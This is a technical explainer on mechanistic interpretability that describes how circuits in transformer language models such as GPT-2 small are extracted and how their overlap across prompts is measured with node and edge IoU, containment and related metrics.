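# Measuring the overlap between circuits found on different prompts

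## What a circuit is and what comparing two of them involves

A circuit is a small part of a language model's internal computation that accounts for one of the model's behaviours, such as ending a sentence with the right person's name. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the operations inside the network. Researchers extract circuits from the model's activity on particular prompts, and different prompts may yield different circuits. They can compare the circuits from two prompts to find out whether the model handled both in the same way.

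A researcher can compare two circuits by counting the parts they share, weighting those parts by importance, adding up the edits that would turn one circuit into the other, or running the model on one prompt with only the other prompt's circuit left intact. Each method gives a number that depends partly on choices the researcher made while extracting the circuits.

### The computation graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later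 components take their input from that sum (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens.

Since the stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into contributions from all the components before it. The nodes of the computation graph are the attention heads and MLP blocks, plus an input node for the embeddings and an output node for the logits. An edge from node u to node v is the part of v's input that u supplied. Nothing automatically removes a contribution from the sum, so a head in layer 1 has edges to components in layer 9 as well as in layer 2.

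GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, is the usual test case. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, so *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) lists 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as candidate parts of a circuit. The model has far more edges. Each head reads from the residual stream through three sets of weights, for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Counting these inputs separately gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total of 32,491.

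A circuit keeps very few of the edges in a model's computational graph. Researchers worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The version of their circuit in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) has 262 edges, under 1% of the graph.

The graph can also be more detailed. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component its own node at every token position, which raises GPT-2 small's edge count to about 590,000 on prompts of ordinary length. Other work splits the MLP blocks into single neurons. In the models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), this raises the number of nodes from 234–1,188 to 229,376–350,208. Two circuits are comparable only if their graphs have the same level of detail.

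### Extracting a circuit

Extracting a circuit starts with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the detail that determines the answer. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues corrupt such sentences by changing the second "John" to a third name, say "Sally", so that nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John. A metric measures the behaviour as one number, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 1,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones.

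Activation patching measures how much of that gap depends on a given edge. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then runs the clean prompt again, replacing the contribution along the chosen edge with the one from the corrupted run. If the logit difference dropped from 3.8 to 3.0, the edge would receive an attribution score of 0.8. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 of these runs for each pair of prompts, and the computation required grows with the size of the model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model by present standards, has 386,713 edges in the graph that *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) uses.

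Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores together. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as a node's input changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the sending node's clean and corrupted outputs approximates the effect of the swap. The approximation goes wrong where the gradient at the clean prompt is almost flat, even though the full swap would alter the answer a good deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points on a straight line between the embeddings of the two prompts. They call the result EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, and it gives the edge from u to v the score

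$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of node u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts' embeddings, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of v, and $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed. A positive score means that corrupting the edge would make the metric fall. With $m = 1$ the formula is plain EAP; Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, so that five forward and backward passes, plus one run on the corrupted prompt, take the place of tens of thousands of interventions.

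The extra steps in EAP-IG matter on some tasks. In subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"), circuits found by plain EAP recovered none of GPT-2 small's behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, because little else works without that edge.

Even so, the scores are rough. Across six tasks, EAP-IG scores correlated with true patching scores at above 0.8, but the method estimated the size of individual effects poorly. Activation patching and its approximations also score edges one at a time, but Wu and Barez point out that the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects. Better estimation would not remove this limit. Edges with middling scores may therefore be included in or left out of a circuit for reasons that have little to do with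 the model.

### Choosing which edges to keep

Scores do not yet make a circuit; the researcher still has to draw a line. One criterion for where to draw it is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, that is, set to zero, to an average or to its value on another input:

$$F = \frac{m_C - b'}{b - b'}$$

with $m_C$ for the metric when only the circuit is intact, $b$ for the full model's metric on the clean prompt and $b'$ for its metric on the corrupted prompt.

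The simplest selection rule, top-K, keeps a fixed number or percentage of the highest-scoring elements. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mostly compare circuits made of the top 5% of edges, while Li and Subramani report most results for the top 10% of nodes. Researchers usually rank by absolute value because some components, including several heads in IOI, make the correct answer less likely but are still part of how the model arrives at its output. The main alternative is a score threshold, which keeps every edge above a set value.

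Under the smallest-faithful-set rule, a circuit's size depends on its performance. Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 edges, then 40, and so on up to 1,000, or 2,000 if necessary. To compare tasks, they used the smallest circuit for each task that reached 85% faithfulness. They built each circuit by starting at the output node and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into a node already in the circuit. Unlike simply taking the top-ranked edges, this prevents the circuit from filling up with components whose output goes nowhere. They then deleted any node that received no input from within the circuit.

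These rules affect a comparison differently. Top-K makes all circuits the same size, so a prompt whose answer depends on a few strong edges gets a circuit that also includes many weak ones. Under a threshold or a faithfulness target, the sizes vary, sometimes widely. For example, the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" followed by "gems") was much larger than those for the other tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied. Thresholds are also sensitive to the scale of the attribution scores, which are in the units of the metric. If all the scores on one prompt are twice those on another, the same threshold admits more edges on the first.

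### Circuits for a dataset and circuits for one prompt

Most published circuits describe a whole dataset of prompts. The researcher writes hundreds of prompts for a task, scores every edge on each prompt, and selects edges by their average score. Li and Subramani instead extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then keep the components that occur in at least a given fraction of those circuits. Their main results use a threshold of one half.

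Averaging edge scores over many prompts reduces the effect of gradient noise, which can give an edge a high score on a single prompt. Wu and Barez, who call dataset circuits "capability circuits" and single-prompt ones "query circuits", compared the two on IOI in GPT-2 small. With 1,000 edges, the dataset circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset, while circuits for individual prompts recovered on average less than 50% of its performance on their own prompt. For one IOI sentence, the standard method failed to find a faithful circuit, but circuits found on some paraphrases of the sentence recovered the model's answer to it. The extraction method is therefore sometimes the reason a single-prompt circuit is poor, and it may also be the reason two such circuits differ.

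Averaging over prompts returns one circuit whether or not the prompts share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks. Half of their prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =", and the other half asked which object was in a given box. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit extracted from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions, the same as a circuit extracted from additions alone. On the box questions it had a faithfulness of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the circuit extracted from those questions alone. Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither. The mixed circuit was largely a combination of two circuits, which could not be inferred from its high faithfulness.

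The same could happen unintentionally within a single task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) both report that different sentence templates for one task correspond to different circuits. Comparing two dataset circuits may therefore mean comparing two blends of template-specific circuits. Single-prompt circuits avoid this blending but are noisier.

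### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, a kind of single-prompt graph with different nodes. These nodes are mostly features, which are directions in the model's activations that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "say a word beginning with D". The auxiliary network, called a transcoder, replaces the model's MLP blocks. Besides the features active on the prompt, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and the error, which is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

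An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of s multiplied by the strength of its direct connection to t. The calculation freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt, so each feature's input is exactly the sum of the edges that lead into it. The method requires no corrupted prompt, and the *circuit-tracer* software (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes the graph from a single prompt without a dataset or a task metric.

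In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't explain because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Two attribution graphs could therefore match even if different computations determined where the heads attended on the two prompts.

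The full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning with the default settings cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The amount of pruning affects which nodes and edges are left to compare, much as the choice of K does for component circuits. The graph also describes a substitute for the model. Error nodes make the substitute's output match the model's on the given prompt, but they don't guarantee that both compute it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by perturbing features in the model itself.

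### Why researchers compare circuits across prompts

Working out what each part of a circuit does is laborious, and researchers do it on a limited set of prompts. They then tend to present the result as the way the model performs the task. Rai and colleagues object that the standard procedure does not test whether this is true. One way to test it is to extract circuits from different prompts and compare them. If the circuits have little in common, an explanation of how the model handles one prompt may not apply to another.

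Whether a circuit carries over to other prompts also matters for tests and interventions. Suppose an engineer disables an attention head and an unwanted answer disappears on one prompt. Whether it also disappears on a rewording depends on whether the model uses that head there. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes using the concentration of circuits across templates as a rough guide to how much to trust an intervention. Wu and Barez consider higher-stakes cases, such as a clinician who asks a model whether a patient should have surgery and needs to know that the answer does not rest on a spurious cue. A circuit could help settle that for this patient's question, but it would be evidence about the next patient's only if there were grounds to think that the model answers both in the same way.

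### Two example circuits

A toy model illustrates the measures of overlap. Its computation graph has six nodes, in the order I (input), A, B, C, D and O (output). Every node can send its output to every later one, which makes 15 possible edges. Circuit P comes from prompt 1 and circuit Q from prompt 2. The attribution scores are invented, and a dash means the edge is not in the circuit.

| Edge | Score in P | Score in Q |
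|---|---|---|
| I→A | 6 | 12 |
| A→C | 5 | 10 |
| C→O | 8 | 16 |
| A→O | 1 | – |
| I→B | – | 2 |
| B→C | – | 2 |
| B→O | – | 2 |
| I→D | – | 3 |
| D→O | – | 3 |

Both circuits contain the chain from I through A and C to O, and every score along it is twice as high on prompt 2 as on prompt 1. P also has a weak direct edge from A to O. Q lacks that edge but has five others that run through B and D, all weak compared with the main chain.

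## Deciding which parts of two circuits are the same part

The toy circuits P and Q share three edges if two edges count as the same whenever they connect the same two components. Under a looser rule that compares only nodes, every node of P also occurs in Q. A stricter rule could also require each component to act at the same place in both prompts. Suppose attention head A acts at the first name in prompt 1 and at the second name in prompt 2. Then I→A and A→C no longer match under the stricter rule, and the number of shared edges falls from three to one.

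### Nodes, edges and smaller units

An edge has a node at each end, so two circuits that share an edge also share two nodes. But circuits can share two nodes without sharing the edge between them. For example, circuits P and Q both contain nodes A and O, but only P contains the edge A→O. Comparing nodes is therefore more lenient than comparing edges. Nodes can also be large. One MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and two prompts could both depend on that block without depending on any of the same neurons.

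Comparing edges also requires deciding what counts as one edge. Merging the edges into a head's queries, keys and values would equate a contribution that changes where the head attends with one that changes what it copies. An even finer unit is an edge together with the direction it carries, because components in GPT-2 small send each other 768-dimensional vectors, and the same edge could carry different information on different prompts.

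| Unit | What has to agree for a match | Possible elements in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Node | head or MLP block | 156 |
| Edge into a head | sender and receiver | 10,296 |
| Edge, with queries, keys and values separate | sender, receiver and type of input | 32,491, including edges into MLP blocks and the output |
| Edge at a token position | sender, receiver and position | about 590,000 |
| Edge into a head, with direction | sender, receiver and direction | 658,944 |

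Fine-grained elements are less likely to match by accident than coarse ones. However, a mismatch between them is weaker evidence that the circuits differ, because the extraction method may have selected a different one of two edges with nearly equal scores in each circuit.

### Token position

Most automatic methods ignore position. They add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in the prompt, then include the edge at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes two ways this misranks edges. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another has a total of zero, although it matters a great deal at both. An edge with small effects at many tokens can also outrank an edge with a large effect at one.

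Both errors are common in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges by score twice, once taking absolute values before summing over positions and once after. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method on different subsets of the data. Using each edge's largest score at any position instead of its sum changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% in the control. Two circuits found on identical prompts can therefore differ in about a sixth of their strongest edges because the scores were aggregated differently.

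Keeping positions separate avoids these errors but requires deciding which position in one prompt corresponds to which in the other. Literal matching pairs the third token of one prompt with the third token of the other, and so on. This works for the greater-than prompts, which all have the same number of tokens in the same order. But if one prompt has an extra token near the beginning, every later token moves by one place, and two circuits that do the same thing may appear to have almost nothing in common.

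The alternative is to match tokens by role. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* does this with a schema, which divides each prompt into consecutive spans and labels them. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" are both the subject, although one is a single word and the other is two. The method first scores edges between individual tokens, then assigns each of them to an edge between spans. The score of a span-level edge e is

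$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $g_x$ gives the token-level scores on prompt x, and $f_x(e)$ contains the token-level edges of x that run between the two spans. Summing within a span means that positive and negative scores can still cancel, though only among the tokens of that span. A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt; the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas that people designed and applied by hand.

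Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used role labels to compare circuits across differently worded prompts in *The Validation Gap*. They studied how small language models detect arithmetic mistakes, such as "5 + 8 = 16" in the solution to a word problem. They wrote eight templates of different lengths and sentence structures. Within a template, every prompt has the same number of tokens, so they could score each edge at each position. They then gave the positions role labels that carry over from one template to another, and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reached 99–101% faithfulness on each template.

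In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the four models, 53 edges were in the circuits for all eight templates when the mistake was in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). These edges alone had almost perfect average faithfulness. This supports the labels as well as the circuit, since the shared edges would be unlikely to preserve the behaviour so well if the labels had paired the wrong tokens. For mistakes in the calculation itself, the researchers had to relax the requirement to five of the eight templates, which gave a circuit of 245 edges, including 49 of the 53 from the other circuit.

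Roles are less obvious when two prompts put the same information in a different order. Both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Matching by order pairs Mary in one sentence with John in the other, while matching by role pairs the two Marys. Matching by role seems better if the model keeps track of who receives the drink. If it instead selects whichever name came second, role labels describe the task better than the computation.

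### Matching the direction an edge carries

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Gabriel Franco and colleagues, compares these choices of unit on a large set of IOI prompts. Its extraction method, ACC++, traces what makes each attention head attend where it does. The score that determines how strongly a head attends from a destination token d to a source token s is

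$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The sum on the right comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs. If, for example, $u_k$ meant "needs a name" and $v_k$ meant "is a name", that pair would make the head attend from tokens with the first property to tokens with the second.

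Since the residual stream is a sum, each earlier component contributes separately along each direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals. ACC++ estimates each signal's effect on the attention weight by averaging gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges. It then removes signals in order of estimated effect until the weight drops below a threshold, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards. It needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

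ACC++ finds much smaller circuits than its predecessor, ACC. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154. Franco and colleagues found that many of the omitted components were unnecessary for the attention decisions, so a comparison that included them would partly measure noise. The threshold is a rule of thumb, though. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP block to produce its output, so two circuits could match even if the computations leading into their MLP blocks differed.

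### Families of prompts

The main dataset has 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In the ABBA order the indirect object comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the BABA order it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Franco and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (similar in size) and Gemma-2 2B (about two billion parameters), and traced a circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly.

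They represented each circuit as a list of ones and zeros showing which elements it contained. The elements were nodes, edges, or edges paired with a singular-vector direction. They then calculated the Jaccard distance between each pair of circuits. This distance is one minus the intersection-over-union (IoU), the share of elements in either circuit that are in both. Finally, they grouped the circuits by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each circuit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average.

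Circuits from different templates looked fairly similar when compared by their nodes. Comparing edges gave sharper clusters, and adding the direction separated the templates further. A finer unit tends to increase the distance between any two circuits, so larger distances alone would be weak evidence that the templates differ. But circuits from prompts of the same type also stayed closer to one another than to the rest. The models seem to use many of the same heads and MLP blocks on all the prompts but connect them differently and send different signals through them.

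The way prompts grouped by circuit depended on the model. GPT-2 small's circuits divided cleanly into ABBA and BABA, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more and smaller clusters, which followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither the ABBA/BABA distinction nor the wording explained much. According to an earlier version of the paper, two Gemma circuits from the same template differed on average almost as much as two circuits from the whole dataset. Franco and colleagues conclude that Gemma is sensitive to details of the prompt that their templates do not capture. Noisy extraction could also produce this result by making all of Gemma's circuits differ, and the distances alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

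The circuits also varied in size. The earlier version of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that GPT-2 small used an average of 201 edge–direction pairs on ABBA prompts and 247 on BABA prompts, so some of the distance between the two families would remain even if the smaller circuits lay entirely inside the larger ones. Gemma's circuits averaged between 54 and 140 nodes, depending on the wording. The ICML 2026 version keeps the finding that circuits form clusters and adds a comparison of languages.

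ACC++ records which two tokens a head connects, but Franco and colleagues left this out of the lists they used for clustering. In Pythia-160M, for example, head (4,5) (layer 4, head 5) responds to the repeated name in two of the wordings. One of these wordings also contains the phrase "commuting to the station", so the "to" at the end of the prompt is the second one. On that prompt, the head also acts at the final "to", apparently marking it as the word that introduces the recipient. The two circuits share this head as a single node if positions are ignored, but one circuit has an element that the other lacks if positions are included.

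### One head with different signals

Clustering can show that circuits differ but not how. To find out, Franco and colleagues chose the circuit in each cluster with the smallest average distance to the others as its representative. For every attention head in a representative, they combined the incoming signals into two summary vectors, one for the destination token and one for the source token. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the summaries for the same head in different representatives. A value of 1 means the signals point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.

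Cosine similarity is less sensitive to small changes than a test of whether two edges use the same singular vector. If a signal lies between two singular directions, a small change can move it across the selection threshold. The edges then count as a mismatch under the yes-or-no test, even though their cosine similarity changes only slightly.

Many heads in GPT-2 small received similar signals on ABBA and BABA prompts. Head (9,9), a name mover, which copies the indirect object's name to the output, was an exception. It belongs to the circuit for both prompt types and its destination signals arrived at the same token, the final "to", but the signals for the two types had a negative cosine similarity.

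On the BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, the signals mark Kelly as the second item in a parallel pair. Four heads write this information to the "Kelly" token, and head (8,6) writes a matching signal to "to", which leads head (9,9) to attend to Kelly rather than Jack. This would not work on the ABBA prompt, where the indirect object, Justin, is the first of the two names, so head (9,9) depends there on more general cues about sentence structure, such as whether a token repeats or mirrors an earlier one. On both prompts, however, the same five MLP blocks mark the correct name as a proper noun, which also leads head (9,9) to attend to it.

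A comparison of nodes would correctly count head (9,9) as shared, since the head does the same job on both prompts, but it would miss that the signal that determines which name it copies is different. Disabling the head would affect both kinds of prompt, while removing the "second item" signal should mainly affect BABA prompts.

The evidence for this account has some gaps. Each family is represented by one prompt, and the two prompts differ in wording as well as name order. Wording seems an unlikely explanation in GPT-2 small, because its circuits did not cluster by wording, but the comparison doesn't rule it out. The descriptions of the signals are also a language model's proposals, based on passages of ordinary text and code in which each signal was strong. For the "second item" signal, these passages included code with the variables x and y and text about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2.

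A second language-model prompt then checked whether each description fitted the strongest passages better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. The evidence for the signals themselves is stronger, because removing groups of them often changed the model's performance on IOI while barely altering the residual stream.

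Gemma-2 2B also had heads that appeared in two circuits but received different inputs in each. Even between two wordings whose clusters overlapped, the signals that heads (1,4) and (8,1) received had weak or near-zero similarity, while head (5,0) received almost identical signals at the word "and".

### The same task in different languages

Translating a prompt changes all its words but not the task, so it is a stronger test of the choice of unit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Same But Different* whether models use the same circuit for IOI prompts in English and Chinese. Franco and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can reuse components across languages. They found such reuse themselves in mGPT, a multilingual language model, using 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

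When directions were included, the circuits first divided by name order, regardless of language. For example, the circuit for an English ABBA prompt was closer to the circuit for a French ABBA prompt than to the one for an English BABA prompt. Within each order, the circuits grouped by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others. The average distance between the circuits for two languages rose with the linguistic distance between the languages. The correlation was 0.83 for differences in syntax and 0.88 for distance in the language family tree. For Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

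These correlations are based on six pairs of languages, and each language appears in three of the pairs, so the six values are not independent. The authors regard the result as suggestive. The order of the clusters is perhaps more informative, because it means that swapping two names, which most readers would consider a trivial change, altered the circuits more than translating the whole sentence did.

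### Features in attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, each transcoder feature has a layer and an index number, so the simplest rule is to match features that share both. This works only if both graphs use the same transcoder. Feature 500 in one transcoder has no particular relation to feature 500 in another, and training a transcoder again on the same model can produce a different set of features.

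Even when two circuits use the same transcoder, matching features by index can miss a shared mechanism. Gemma-2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose it does this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. On a prompt about Oakland, it might go from Oakland to California and then to Sacramento in the same way. The features for Texas and California have different indices, as do the features that promote the two answers, so the graphs could share little apart from features for "capital" and "state". Features can also be narrower than the researcher's categories. If one feature responds to Texas in discussions of geography and another to Texas in discussions of sport, two prompts that both involve Texas may activate different features.

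Grouping features by meaning avoids this. Ameisen and colleagues combine related features into "supernodes" when they interpret their graphs. A researcher could label one supernode "the state containing the city" and match it across the Dallas and Oakland prompts. However, the measured overlap would then depend heavily on the choice of label. With the label "a place", the graphs would match on many more prompts, including some that require no reasoning about states. To leave less room for choosing labels that make the graphs agree, the researcher could fix the groups before looking at the second graph, for instance by recording which features respond to a separate set of test prompts.

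The "second item" signal in GPT-2 small shows how much grouping can change a count. Four heads write it to the "Kelly" token, which counts as four elements if the unit is an edge and one if the unit is the meaning. If four other heads wrote the same information on a different BABA prompt, the two circuits would share none of these edges but would match completely by meaning. Whether that should count as the same mechanism depends on whether the explanation is about which components pass on the information or what information they pass on.

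## Node and edge intersection-over-union

Once a researcher has decided which elements of two circuits match, the simplest comparison is to count the matches and divide by a total. The usual total is the number of elements that occur in at least one of the circuits, which gives the intersection-over-union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}(P,Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|} = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P| + |Q| - |P \cap Q|}$$

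Here $|P|$ is the number of elements in circuit P, and $P \cap Q$ contains the elements in both circuits. The elements are edges for edge IoU and nodes for node IoU. The value is 0 if the circuits share no elements and 1 if they have exactly the same elements.

The toy circuits P and Q share three of the nine distinct edges that appear in either circuit, so their edge IoU is 3/9, or 0.33. All four of P's nodes are among Q's six, so their node IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. But two of the shared nodes are the input and the output, which every circuit contains. Without them, P has only A and C, Q has A, B, C and D, and the node IoU falls to 2/4, or 0.50. Excluding these nodes can matter for small circuits from single prompts, though it would make little difference for a circuit with a hundred nodes.

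### Why node IoU is usually higher

Node IoU is a more lenient measure than edge IoU, and models also have far fewer nodes than edges. A circuit with a few hundred of GPT-2 small's edges may include most of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks.

Two circuits that each contain most of the nodes must share many of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of circuits for the same task, using a search method that keeps the number of edges small but doesn't directly limit the number of nodes. On the IOI task, one circuit had 68% of the nodes and the other 73%. These add up to 141%, so at least 41% of the nodes had to be in both circuits, and the node IoU could not have been below 0.41. It was 0.64, while the edge IoU was 0.04. Across all the tasks, node IoU ranged from 0.49 to 0.67 and edge IoU from 0.04 to 0.06. The same pair of circuits can therefore look fairly similar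 or almost unrelated, depending on whether nodes or edges are compared.

Edge IoU can be higher than node IoU when circuits share a dense core but differ in long, thin side paths. Suppose two circuits share four nodes and all six possible edges between them, and each circuit also has its own chain of three nodes connecting two of the shared nodes. Each chain adds three nodes and four edges, so the node IoU is 4/10, or 0.40, and the edge IoU is 6/14, or 0.43.

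### Circuits of unequal size

P has four edges and Q has eight, which limits their IoU. Even if Q contained every edge of P, they would share only four edges out of eight. In general, the IoU of two circuits cannot exceed the size of the smaller one divided by the size of the larger one:

$$\text{IoU}(P,Q) \le \frac{\min(|P|,|Q|)}{\max(|P|,|Q|)}$$

For the edges of P and Q, this ceiling is 0.50, so their IoU of 0.33 is two thirds of the maximum. Their node IoU of 0.67 is at its ceiling because Q contains all of P's nodes. A low IoU could therefore mean that two circuits contain different elements or just that one is much larger. A difference in size may be a finding in itself if one prompt requires more computation, but it may also result from the selection rule, such as a fixed score threshold.

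Three other measures treat size differently: intersection-over-minimum (IoM), containment and the Dice coefficient.

| Measure | Calculation | Edges of P and Q | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | shared ÷ in either circuit | 3/9 = 0.33 | whether a low value comes from different edges or different sizes |
| IoM | shared ÷ size of the smaller circuit | 3/4 = 0.75 | how many other edges the larger circuit has, and which circuit is larger |
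| Containment of P in Q | shared ÷ size of P | 3/4 = 0.75 | Q's other edges |
| Containment of Q in P | shared ÷ size of Q | 3/8 = 0.38 | P's other edges |
| Dice | twice the shared number ÷ sum of the sizes | 6/12 = 0.50 | the same as IoU |

IoM can reach 1 even when two circuits differ in size, but it can make a large circuit look similar to every other circuit. If Q contained all 15 possible edges of the toy graph, its IoM with any other circuit would be 1. Dice contains the same information as IoU, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). It ranks pairs of circuits in the same order as IoU but gives higher values when IoU is between 0 and 1.

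Containment is the most informative if both directions are reported. The two values for P and Q show that most of P recurs in Q, that most of Q is absent from P, and that Q is twice as large. They are also enough to recover the IoU:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{c_P} + \frac{1}{c_Q} - 1$$

where $c_P$ is the containment of P in Q and $c_Q$ is the containment of Q in P. Which direction matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether the model reuses circuit P on prompt 2 needs the containment of P in Q, 0.75. For a researcher who has worked out what every edge in P does and wants to know how much of Q this explains, the relevant figure is 0.38.

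Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, reported both IoU and IoM for circuits of very different sizes. They trained a small transformer to perform ten edits on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each edit, they looked for a small set of neuron activations that could preserve the model's output with all other activations replaced by averages. Their nodes are single activations instead of heads and MLP blocks.

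Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting (moving the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and IoMs of about 0.60. These IoUs and IoMs describe nearly the same amount of overlap, even though the IoMs are much higher. If two circuits have 100 nodes each and share 60, their IoM is 0.60 and their IoU is 60/140, or 0.43.

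Size had a larger effect on comparisons with the copying circuit, the smallest of the ten. It kept about 13% of the activations, while the circuit for "prepend", which puts the second of two strings before the first, kept 39%. Even if the prepend circuit had contained the whole copying circuit, their IoU could not have been above about 0.34. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the copying circuit is largely embedded in the others, which they could not have learned from IoU alone.

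The sizes also depended on how strongly the search penalised large circuits. When Mondorf and colleagues made the penalty a hundred times weaker, the copying circuit grew from 13% to 30% of the activations, and the string-repeating circuit from 20% to 65%. Both versions of each circuit reproduced the model's output well, but the highest possible IoU between the copying and string-repeating circuits fell from 0.67 to 0.46.

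### Percentages and their denominators

Researchers often report overlap as a percentage without stating the denominator. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined whether GPT-2 small's IOI circuit carries over to prompts that mention the indirect object more than once. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" into the middle of the usual sentence, so that both names occur twice, and another adds a third mention of Mary. Node overlap with the original circuit was 100% for both variants, while edge overlap was 92% for the first and 85% for the second.

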